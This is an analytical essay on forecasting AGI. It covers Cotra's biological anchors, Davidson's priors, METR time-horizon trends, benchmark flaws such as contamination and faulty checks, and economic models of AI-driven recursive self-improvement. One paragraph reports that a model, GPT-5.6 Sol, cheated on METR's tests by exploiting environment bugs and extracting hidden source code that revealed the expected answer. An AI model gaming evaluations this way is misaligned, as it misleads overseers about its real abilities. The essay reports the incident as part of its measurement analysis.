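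PaLM fell far short of an adult's abilities, so a lifetime's worth of computation is not enough by itself, at least with the methods of 2022. This is consistent with Carlsmith's figure, which estimates the computing power needed to run a mind once somebody has the software. A baby's brain also starts with structure shaped by hundreds of millions of years of evolution, whereas a new network starts with random numbers. The lifetime total of 10²⁴ FLOP is also uncertain. Across Carlsmith's preferred range it runs from 10²² to 10²⁶, and at 10²¹ FLOP per second it would be 10³⁰, which is still far beyond any training run.

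Cotra had anticipated this problem. The raw figure implied a substantial chance that AlphaStar, a program DeepMind trained to play the video game *StarCraft II*, already used enough compute to be transformative, which it obviously wasn't. So she raised the median by a factor of ten thousand, to 10²⁸, and gave the anchor little weight. The adjustment was reasonable, but she made it partly because AI had not yet transformed anything. An anchor is little help in predicting when transformative AI will arrive if forecasters move it when developers get near it.

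### Do brains constrain machines?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an imaginary dialogue with Moravec, Open Philanthropy and others. He argued mainly that machines and brains use computation differently, so the amount a brain uses puts almost no limit on what a machine will need. Moravec could have been right about the brain's computing speed and still have had no idea what people could do with a computer that fast. Yudkowsky expected AGI to come from a method nobody had yet found, for which Cotra's quantities might not even be defined.

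Holden Karnofsky, who had used Cotra's work in his own forecasts, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. He agreed that a new method might replace deep learning, the training of large neural networks, but argued that this could only make the date earlier. If training a brain-sized network by brute force would work, somebody will have done it or found a cheaper method by the time a project can afford it. On this view, the estimate is a soft upper bound on how long AI will take.

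That argument depends on the brute-force method working, which Yudkowsky doubted. He suspected that a scaled-up GPT would stop improving "not very far beyond the GPT-3 level". This now looks wrong, or at least much too pessimistic. Alexander points out that performance has kept improving with compute much as Cotra assumed, and that no new paradigm has replaced deep learning. But developers have changed their methods, notably by letting models use more computation on a question before answering, so nobody has tested exactly the design Yudkowsky had in mind.

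However, Karnofsky defends an upper bound, which is a weaker claim than Cotra's. She wrote that her probabilities were most reasonably read as a rough central estimate, neither cautious nor aggressive. An upper bound of 2050 is compatible with AI arriving in 2027, so it doesn't help a reader judge which date is more likely.

Yudkowsky also noticed that Cotra's median was exactly 30 years away, which is where Platt's law, an old joke, puts every AI forecast. He suspected that a model with so many adjustable inputs had landed on a comfortable number. Karnofsky replied that his own median was 40 years and that he knew people who had studied the same report and arrived at 15 or less. That answers the charge that the framework pushes everyone to 30 years, but if careful people can get anything from 15 to 40 years out of it, most of the forecast comes from the inputs they choose.

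The evolution anchor attracts more criticism than its effect on the forecast warrants. Cotra assumed about 10²¹ ancestors alive at any time, each with the computing power of a nematode worm. Critics object that this counts only the brains. Evolution also tested those brains against weather, predators and food supplies, and simulating that environment would take far more compute, so 10⁴¹ isn't a safe ceiling. On the other hand, modern training adjusts a network in the direction that reduces its errors, which ought to take far less compute than waiting for helpful random mutations. Dropping the anchor and sharing its 10 per cent weight among the others would move the median by only a few years. Even if the anchor had contributed nothing to the chance of success by 2050, that chance would rise only from 47 to 52 per cent.

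### The number that went wrong

The assumption about algorithms mattered much more, and Cotra said she had spent less time on it than on any other main part of the model. She relied mostly on research by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who compared programs for recognising images. By 2019 the best program could match AlexNet, a program from 2012, with 44 times less compute, which means the compute needed had halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower halving, every two or three years, because researchers had been working directly on that benchmark and nobody could yet work directly on transformative AI.

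Alexander draws on a 2025 assessment by John Crox, who compared Cotra's assumptions with later data from Epoch AI. Cotra was close on spending and the price of compute, but she did not account for longer training runs. She also assumed that algorithms would improve about 1.3-fold a year, when they actually improved about 3-fold. Total effective compute, meaning physical compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency, grew 10.7-fold a year, compared with 3.6-fold under her assumptions.

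GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP in 2020. If transformative AI takes 10³⁵, developers need a trillion-fold increase, which would take about 22 years at 3.6-fold growth a year and 12 years at 10.7-fold. The faster growth rate moves the date from 2042 to 2032 without any change in the assumptions about the brain.

In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn, who later ran the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, reworked Cotra's code with faster algorithmic progress. *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* gives his median for AGI as 2030 or earlier. He also objected that Cotra had entered the rates of progress into the model as single numbers instead of ranges, which made its forecasts overconfident. With ranges, she would probably have given more than 8 per cent to 2030.

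It still isn't obvious which rate of algorithmic progress to use. Estimates published in 2025 run from about 3-fold to about 60-fold a year, largely because researchers define progress differently. One measure is how quickly the compute a language model needs to predict text with a given accuracy falls. Another is how little compute a newer system needs to match a test score that only the best system reached last year. The second gives a much faster rate, because developers who are catching up can copy known methods and even train on the stronger system's answers. Cotra's calculation, though, needs the rate at which research reduces the compute needed for something nobody has done before. With a 60-fold rate and physical compute growing 3.6-fold a year, it would take about five years to cover the twelve factors of ten, so transformative AI would have arrived in 2025.

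In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to 2040. She recalls that in 2020 she had given it about a 15 per cent chance of arriving by 2036. According to Epoch AI, she had lowered her estimate of what would count as transformative and become more confident that scaling up deep learning would achieve it. Other forecasters who start from compute have also moved their dates earlier, and Sarma and colleagues report that forecasts from such models now centre on the 2030s.

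People still disagree about how much credit the original deserves. When Crox put the newer data into a later model by Tom Davidson, which also allows for AI speeding up AI research, its date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030. Alexander sees this as a partial vindication, since correcting one or two inputs gives a date that many people now find plausible. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) replies that the hard part was always estimating how much compute AGI needs, and that Cotra got this badly wrong. It is too early to accept either verdict. The trends could be checked, and Cotra got one of them badly wrong, but nobody will know how good her estimate of the compute requirement was until someone builds AGI. Agreement with current opinion doesn't test the corrected model, especially since models like it helped to form that opinion.

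In 2023 Epoch AI proposed the Direct Approach, which estimates the compute requirement without reference to the brain. As developers add compute, a language model's predictions of human writing get closer to the best possible ones, along a fairly regular curve. The smaller the gap, the more a judge has to read to tell the model's writing from a person's. If each word shifts the judge's odds by 1 per cent on average, reaching odds of ten to one takes about 230 words, or about 460 if each word shifts them by half a per cent. The forecaster can then extend the curve to the point where a judge couldn't tell the two apart over the length of, say, a scientific paper. A system that can write such papers can presumably do the thinking in them, so the compute at that point is meant as an upper bound on the requirement. The forecaster still has to choose the length of text and assume that the curve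 holds well beyond the range anyone has measured.

### Counting the years of failure

Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, tried to forecast when AGI would arrive using almost no knowledge of how AI works. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, defines AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. He treats each year since 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field, as one attempt to build AGI. He assumes that the chance of success is unknown but the same every year, so each failure is evidence that it is low.

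The textbook answer to problems like this is Laplace's rule of succession, which puts the chance that the next attempt succeeds at 1/(n + 2) after n failures and no successes. This gives the first attempt a one-half chance, which is absurd for AGI. Someone who applied the rule in 1956, counting each year as one attempt, would have been 95 per cent sure of success within twenty years.

Davidson's remedy is to choose a more sensible chance for the first year. Take 1 in 300. This amounts to starting as if one had already watched 300 attempts and seen one succeed. Each real failure adds one to the number of attempts, so after n failed years the chance for the next year is 1/(n + 300), and the chance of another failure is (n + 299)/(n + 300). To get the chance of failing m years in a row, multiply the yearly chances:

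(n + 299)/(n + 300) × (n + 300)/(n + 301) × … × (n + m + 298)/(n + m + 299)

Each numerator after the first cancels the denominator before it, which leaves (n + 299)/(n + m + 299). The chance of at least one success is 1 minus this, or m/(n + m + 299). The years from 1956 to 2026 count as 70 failures, so the chance of AGI in the next ten years is 10/(70 + 10 + 299) = 10/379, about 2.6 per cent.

Seventy years of failure lower the yearly chance only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 370, because a starting estimate of 1 in 300 already made a long wait likely. Counting from 2012, when deep learning took off, raises the ten-year chance only to 3.1 per cent.

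The first-year chance matters more. Davidson looked at comparable cases, such as ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field was openly trying to build. In the account published by Open Philanthropy, he favours a value between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, which gives a 0.9 to 5.6 per cent chance of AGI in the next ten years. A commenter on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, a summary of the method, thought the exercise useless because nobody can say what the "first trial" at AGI was, let alone how likely it was to succeed. The complaint has some force, because nobody in 1956 was making a complete attempt at AGI that might have succeeded that year.

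Calendar years are also an odd unit for counting attempts, since far more people work on AI now than in 1970. Suppose success depends on the amount of research, and the next ten years will see as much of it as the past seventy. If one attempt is the average amount of research done in a year over the past seventy, the next decade contains 70 attempts instead of 10. If the first attempt still had a 1 in 300 chance of success, the formula gives 70/(70 + 70 + 299), or about 16 per cent.

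Counting by compute gives a different answer. Suppose the compute used in the largest training run grew by twenty factors of ten between 1956 and 2026 and will grow by six more by 2036. At the average past pace, six factors of ten would have taken 21 years, so the decade counts as 21 attempts and the chance is 21/(70 + 21 + 299), or about 5.4 per cent. These round numbers are only illustrative, but they show that the choice of unit can change the answer severalfold.

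Davidson combined several versions of the rule, and Epoch AI gives the overall result as a 6 per cent chance by 2030, 11 per cent by 2050 and 20 per cent by 2100. Two other models based on broad historical patterns, one counting scientific insights and the other counting past jumps in economic growth, both gave 8 per cent by 2050, while Cotra's model gave 47 per cent. When Epoch AI's staff rated the models, they trusted Cotra's most but disagreed about how much weight to give the historical ones.

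The results differ so much mainly because Davidson deliberately left out nearly everything people have learned about AI. His rule gives the same probability whether the last seventy years produced nothing or systems that fall just short of AGI. That probability is a prior, a starting point before looking at the particular evidence.

To use it, a forecaster has to judge how much more likely that evidence would be if AGI were close. The 2.6 per cent chance equals odds of 10 to 369. If someone thinks today's systems are ten times as likely to exist in a world where AGI arrives by 2036 as in one where it doesn't, the odds become 100 to 369, a chance of 21 per cent. Someone who counts by research starts at odds of 70 to 369 and, with the same judgement, ends at 65 per cent.

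## What do trends in AI performance show?

Forecasters can start with test scores to judge how close today's AI systems are to AGI, but nobody can compare 90 per cent on an easy test with 40 per cent on a hard one. According to Sarma and colleagues, leading benchmarks, the standard tests for AI systems, also often saturate within two years, meaning that the best systems score too close to full marks for the benchmark to distinguish between them. Measuring a trend over many years therefore requires a scale that remains usable after individual benchmarks saturate.

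METR's time horizons measure every AI system on the same scale, human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method, with 50 per cent success as the main standard.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take seconds, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four file names. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and making a program that tests trading strategies run thirty times faster takes eight hours. Skilled professionals with about five years' experience attempted most of the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, which limits the effect of one very slow attempt. The researchers estimated the lengths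 of 21 tasks themselves.

Each AI model then made about eight attempts at each task, and automatic checks marked every attempt as a success or a failure. Models succeed less often as tasks get longer, and the researchers describe the decline with a logistic curve, which is S-shaped:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the model's horizon and β measures how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero, so p is one half. The formula is easier to use as odds: p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^β.

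Suppose a model makes 18 attempts at tasks of each of four lengths:

| Task length | Successes out of 18 | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 16 | 8 to 1 |
| 1 hour | 12 | 2 to 1 |
| 4 hours | 6 | 1 to 2 |
| 16 hours | 2 | 1 to 8 |

Each time the length quadruples, the odds fall to a quarter, so β is 1 and the odds are h/t. The odds at one hour are 2, so the horizon is two hours. An 80 per cent chance means odds of 4, which this model reaches at 30 minutes. Real results never fall exactly on a curve, so a computer finds the values of h and β that fit them best. Kwa and colleagues found that 80 per cent horizons were four to six times shorter than 50 per cent horizons, so the example's β of 1 is close to the real values.

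The last step is to plot the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line, which implies a constant doubling time. For example, the horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 214 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025. That 61-fold increase is 5.9 doublings in 29 months, or one about every five months.

### From three minutes to sixteen hours

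In January 2026, METR (2026) remeasured 14 models on 228 tasks. The first five rows below come from that update. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), which Cotra wrote after joining METR.

| Model | Date | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
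| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | March 2026 | At least 16 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

The January values for recent models are slightly too high. According to its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR corrected a mistake on 3 March 2026 in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps fitted curves from becoming extreme. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to a fifth.

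The estimated doubling time depends on the trend line's start date. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days for 2019 to early 2025, with a 95 per cent interval of 166 to 240. The January update gave 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Doubling every 207 days multiplies the horizon by 3.4 in a year, and doubling every 89 days multiplies it by 17. By the middle of 2026, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic had each put the doubling time at about four months, which is an eightfold increase a year.

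Some of the apparent acceleration comes from changes to METR's task suite. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days on the old suite and 131 days on the new one. The new suite also lowered the estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57 per cent and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55 per cent. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (April 2026) thought it impossible to say whether the latest jump was real or a statistical artefact, and quoted METR's David Rein, who called the measurement "extremely noisy".

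Cotra's forecast suggests that at least part of the acceleration is real. In January 2026, the long-run trend implied a horizon of slightly under 20 hours by the end of the year. She allowed for some acceleration and made 24 hours her median, with an 80 per cent chance of a figure below about 40. Seven weeks later, Opus 4.6's horizon was estimated at about 12 hours, and she judged her forecast much too conservative. She did not take the 12-hour figure literally, but she had expected about 2.3 doublings in a year and had apparently seen more than one before the end of winter.

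### How far away is a month?

A working month is about 167 hours, which is 10.4 times Mythos Preview's 16-hour horizon, or 3.4 doublings. That growth takes ten months if the horizon doubles every 89 days and 23 months if it doubles every 207 days. METR tested the model in March 2026, so the horizon would reach a working month in January 2027 at the faster rate or February 2028 at the slower one.

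A forecast for more reliable work can start from the model's horizon at 80 per cent success, about 3.1 hours. Reaching 167 hours, or one month of work, would require 5.75 doublings. At the 4.2-month doubling time that the UK AI Security Institute estimated for the 80 per cent trend, that would take two years, until the spring of 2028. Kwa and colleagues, whose data ended in early 2025, had expected a one-month horizon at 50 per cent success between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

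Each figure in the calculation involves an assumption. Sixteen hours is a lower bound from the edge of METR's range, so the real starting point may be higher. Using a doubling time of 89 days assumes that the pace of 2024 and 2025 will continue, while using 207 days assumes a return to a slower average that includes the GPT-2 and GPT-3 years. Both assume that difficulty keeps growing with task length in the same way beyond a day or two, where METR has almost no tasks to test that assumption.

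Even a large error in the starting point has a fairly small effect on the forecast. If every horizon were ten times too long, the forecast would be off by 3.3 doublings, which is ten months on the fast trend and 23 months on the slow one. Kwa and colleagues trust the slope more than any single horizon because an unusually easy set of tasks raises the estimates for all the models together, which shifts the line without changing its slope much.

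### Too few long tasks

Only 31 of METR's 228 tasks take eight hours or more. METR timed people on just five of those, and the other 26 lengths are estimates. When a model can do most of the suite, completing a few more tasks can greatly change its measured horizon. As a simplified example, suppose β is 1 and all 31 long tasks take exactly eight hours. A model that completes 25 of them has odds of 25 to 6, which puts its horizon at 33 hours. A model that completes 28 has odds of 28 to 3 and a horizon of 75 hours, more than twice as long. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

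The human completion times are uncertain too. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) objects that METR treats each average time as exactly known and ignores the people who tried a task and failed. Counting the failures raises the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. However, the doubling time changes by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that more skilled people had attempted the harder tasks. If they did, METR has underestimated the length of those tasks, and horizons have grown faster than its chart shows.

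Cheating makes a larger difference than any of this. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same tools. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment, or using a forbidden strategy, instead of solving the task as set. On one task the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The model's horizon is anywhere from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR treats such attempts, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. That is a range of 4.6 doublings, or a year and a half of progress at four months each. METR doesn't regard any of these figures as a reliable measure of what the model can do.

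A developer could also lengthen a model's horizon without cheating. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original suite had few tasks that were about 1.5 to 4 hours long, and that many of them were cybersecurity contests. A company that trained its model on such contests would lengthen its horizon even if the model got no better at other software work.

### Tidy tasks and ordinary work

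METR's tasks come with clear instructions and an automatic check. Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that this makes them a poor guide to real jobs. A model doesn't have to work with anybody else, seldom has to manage limited resources and rarely faces serious consequences for a mistake. He concludes that the results provide almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of office workers.

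Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as novelty and an environment that changes during the work. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy ones. Messiness therefore seems to delay when models reach a given level of performance, but not to slow their improvement. However, even the messiest of these tasks had an automatic check, so the comparison doesn't show whether this holds for work that only a person can judge.

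The time a task takes also depends on who does it. When METR gave contractors real problems from its own software projects, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained those projects. The AI systems' results matched their horizons when the length of the problems was measured by the contractors' times, but not when it was measured by the maintainers'. If that ratio held for longer work, a task that takes a newcomer a month would take an experienced employee 9 to 33 hours, or about one to four working days. An AI system with a one-month horizon would then have an even chance of completing such a task.

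Other kinds of work have very different horizons. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that horizons for using a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning tests, but growing at similar rates. That gap is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, so if horizons double every four months, screen use trails by about two years. METR found no area in which progress was clearly slower than exponential, but Tesla's self-driving system was improving at only 0.6 doublings a year, a rate at which a tenfold improvement takes five and a half years.

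The best evidence on ordinary work comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which estimates how often the company's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, complete real research tasks. Between March and October 2026, their success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's curve to the middle of each range gives a 50 per cent horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. The horizon therefore doubled about every five months, which is close to the benchmark trend, although it is far shorter than the horizon on benchmarks.

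At 80 per cent success the same calculation gives task lengths of about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October. These estimates are rough because they lie well outside the ranges OpenAI reported. They fit Ramez Naam's argument in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that at 80 per cent success OpenAI's real horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations from METR's chart predict. On these figures, the agents have become much better at completing long tasks some of the time without becoming much more dependable on short ones. OpenAI cautions that its staff may have handed over different work as the models improved, as the Russian site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). If they delegated harder tasks, the success rates understate the progress.

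METR has begun to test AI on less tidy work. For its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 in September, METR (2026) used five tasks, including a contest to train a language model on a small budget and a collection of conceptual arguments that people had rated. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), which METR published in November, adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker where the work called for judgement. When METR asked the models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful.

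A one-month time horizon would not by itself be a sign of AGI. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* made this objection soon after METR's original study, which many readers had taken as confirmation that AGI would arrive within five years. A system could have a one-month horizon and still fail half of METR's month-long tasks, struggle with visual software and choose poor research questions. It would fall well short of HLMI, which requires the ability to do every task. But it could do a great deal of programming, which is why several models of AI-driven research use the time horizon as an input.

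### Faulty questions and leaked answers

Ordinary benchmarks have most of these weaknesses and some of their own. Tier 4, the hardest level of Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark, contains research-level mathematics problems. When Epoch AI launched it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of them. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, as the Chinese news site QbitAI reported. Models tend to become able to solve problems of similar difficulty at about the same time, so a score can stay near zero for years and then rise from 5 to 98 per cent in fourteen months. The rise was real, but the test can no longer show whether progress is speeding up or stopping.

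The two scores also came from slightly different tests. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a corrected version of FrontierMath after finding errors in 42 per cent of its problems. If the answer key is wrong, a model can lose marks for a correct answer, so correcting the key can raise a model's score even if the model has not improved.

In February 2026 OpenAI audited part of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems taken from real open-source projects. It examined 138 problems that models often failed to solve and found that at least 59.4 per cent had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the whole set, so a flawless programmer who had never seen the answers might struggle to score much above 84 per cent. The checks can also be too lenient. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that project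 maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed SWE-bench's checks, because of poor code quality or broken conventions.

The audit also showed that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, which researchers call contamination. A model that has seen a question and its answer may reproduce the answer from memory, in which case its score is a poor measure of how it would handle a new problem. Public benchmarks are especially exposed because developers train models on huge quantities of text from the internet. To reduce contamination, Sarma and colleagues recommend keeping the questions secret and replacing them regularly.

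Low scores can also mislead. Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level academic questions, includes only questions that the best models got wrong when it was compiled. Kwa and colleagues point out that this filtering biases any comparison with people. It also guarantees a low starting score, since the exam leaves out hard questions that models could already answer. Some of the later rise in scores would have happened even if new models were no better than the old ones, because they would not make exactly the same mistakes.

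A test can be free of errors and leaks and still lack what psychologists call construct validity, meaning that it doesn't measure what it is supposed to measure. According to Second Thoughts, language models had beaten people on a test of reading comprehension by 2018, yet they were useless for most tasks that require reading. People who score well on such a test can usually also read contracts, follow instructions and notice when a letter makes no sense, but we can't assume the same of a machine.

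### Combining many tests into one index

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index is meant to get around the limits of single benchmarks. It gives each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty, and fits these numbers together to match the known scores as closely as possible. The method resembles METR's, except that Epoch AI infers difficulty from how AI systems perform, while METR bases it on how long people take to complete the tasks. When one benchmark saturates, a harder one can replace it, as long as enough models have been tested on both.

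GPT-4 scores 126 on the index, GPT-5 scores 150 and GPT-6 Astra scores 167. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's own version gives a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to iXBT. On these figures, progress has held steady or sped up slightly.

But a point on the index doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of ability. Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that nobody has a scale that measures AI ability in equal steps, as a thermometer measures temperature. Test scores can usually show that one model is better than another, but not how much better, so a claim that progress is accelerating depends on the choice of scale. For example, horizons of one, two, four and eight hours accelerate when plotted in hours but rise steadily when plotted as logarithms.

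The strongest recent claim of acceleration depends on a scale of this kind. In November 2026 METR reported on an eleven-week investigation of Anthropic. The main result, according to the Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that since October 2025 Anthropic's models have gained points on its own version of Epoch AI's index 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This result depends a good deal on the unreleased models. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace.

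Lewis's objection applies here too. If a point near the top of the index represents less improvement than a point lower down, the real acceleration of Anthropic's models could be less than 1.9, and if it represents more, the real acceleration is greater. METR's original suite is little help in deciding which is true, because models reached its 16-hour limit halfway through the year in question.

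## Could AI speed up its own development?

Anthropic's faster progress since October 2025 may have ordinary causes, such as more chips and staff. It may also come partly from Anthropic's own models, which now write most of the company's code. If better AI speeds up AI research, and the research produces better AI, progress could keep accelerating without extra people or computers, as in Good's intelligence explosion. Economists who have modelled the process don't think this is certain, because each improvement may make the next one so much harder to find that progress slows even as the number of AIs doing the research grows.

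### More researchers, harder problems

The simplest model comes from the economist Charles Jones's work on growth. Let A be algorithmic efficiency, the amount of useful work developers get from a given amount of compute, and let R be research effort. Then:

growth rate of A = k × R^λ × A^(−β)

The constant k sets the overall pace. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly good ideas get harder to find as A rises. With a fixed staff, R stays the same and growth slows.

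Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. R therefore rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, growth accelerates, and if it is smaller, growth fades. Suppose λ is 0.75 and the first doubling takes a year:

| Doubling of efficiency | β = 0.5 | β = 1 |
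|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 10.1 months | 14.3 months |
| Third | 8.5 months | 17 months |
| Fourth | 7.1 months | 20.2 months |
| Fifth | 6 months | 24 months |
| First ten together | 5.2 years | 24.6 years |

Both columns assume fully automated research, so automation alone doesn't guarantee an explosion.

Forecasters can estimate the ratio of λ to β from the years when people did the research. If efficiency grew at a steady rate, research effort must have grown just fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. λ times the growth rate of effort then equalled β times the growth rate of efficiency, so dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of effort gives λ/β. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, compared software progress with the number of researchers in the field and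 concluded that the ratio is probably above 1. Part of their evidence is that the compute needed to run leading image-recognition programs fell by a factor of 18 between 2012 and 2017.

But researchers also had increasing amounts of compute for experiments, and leaving that out makes the ratio look too high. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) includes it, using estimates in which staff, experimental compute and efficiency all roughly tripled each year. That makes the ratio 1, on the border between the two columns.

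In the left-hand column, each doubling takes about 16 per cent less time than the one before, so infinitely many would fit into 75 months, which is impossible. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field believes this will happen, and takes it as a sign that something missing from the model must take over first. He suggests the generation time, which is how long an AI system takes to produce its successor. If training and testing a model always takes at least a month, a year can contain at most twelve generations. Even if each were ten times better than the last, the total improvement would be enormous but finite. The curve can become vertical only if the generation time shrinks towards zero.

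Ord also shows that growth can be faster than exponential without ever becoming vertical, for example if A increases at a rate proportional to A × log A. So a forecaster can expect progress to accelerate without expecting it to become infinite on some date.

Eth and Davidson accept that training time is an obstacle, but they point out that better algorithms can shorten training runs. However, if a company uses a tenfold improvement to train a model in three days instead of a month, it can't also use that improvement to train a model with ten times the effective compute.

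### When experiments run short

So far, the model assumes that AI researchers need nothing except chips to run on. In practice they also have to test their ideas, and the tests use a lot of compute. Economists describe inputs that can partly replace each other with a formula that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

R = [γ × E^ρ + (1 − γ) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here E is compute for experiments, L is the labour of human and AI researchers, and γ is the weight on experiments. The elasticity σ measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes and more research labour can make up for fewer experiments, while if σ is below 1, they are complements and each is of limited use without the other. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes E^γ × L^(1−γ).

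Suppose both inputs start at 1 and have equal weight. If only labour increases, research effort changes like this:

| Research labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| Unlimited | 2 | Unlimited | Unlimited |

In the first column ρ is −1, so research effort is 1/(0.5 + 0.5/L). Effort never rises above 2, however large L becomes, because the first 0.5 remains. A company with unlimited AI researchers and a fixed supply of experiments could therefore at most double its research effort, after which harder ideas would slow it down again. Even when σ is 1, only half of λ counts, because labour has half the weight. If λ is 0.75, half of it is 0.375, which is below 0.5, so the accelerating case in the earlier table would fade too.

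Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay between 2014 and 2024, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. Measured with raw compute, σ was 2.58, which would make compute and labour good substitutes. But the leading models also grew, so an experiment at close to full size became more expensive even as compute became cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu counted such experiments instead of raw compute, σ was −0.10. The formula doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

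The data can't settle the question. Both estimates rest on the same 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. For the second estimate, this means assuming that the number of full-size experiments a company could run never changed.

Whether AI could speed up its own development depends mainly on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. If results from small models carry over to large ones, more efficient algorithms let a company run more useful experiments on the same chips, which is one of the workarounds Eth and Davidson propose. Greater efficiency doesn't help if ideas have to be tested near full size, because developers use the same gains to make their leading models more powerful, which makes full-size tests larger too.

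In the simple model, quantity can also replace quality. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that this implies enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates progress in capability, which is the share of research tasks AI can do at all, from progress in efficiency, which is how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of compute.

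An explosion requires AI both to do more research tasks and to become more efficient at them. With Tadepalli's preferred figure for how easily one task can replace another, AI that can do half of all research tasks raises total effort at most sixfold, however efficient it becomes. At 90 per cent of tasks, the limit is about 370-fold. But if AI learns to do more tasks without becoming more efficient, the company only spreads the same chips across more tasks.

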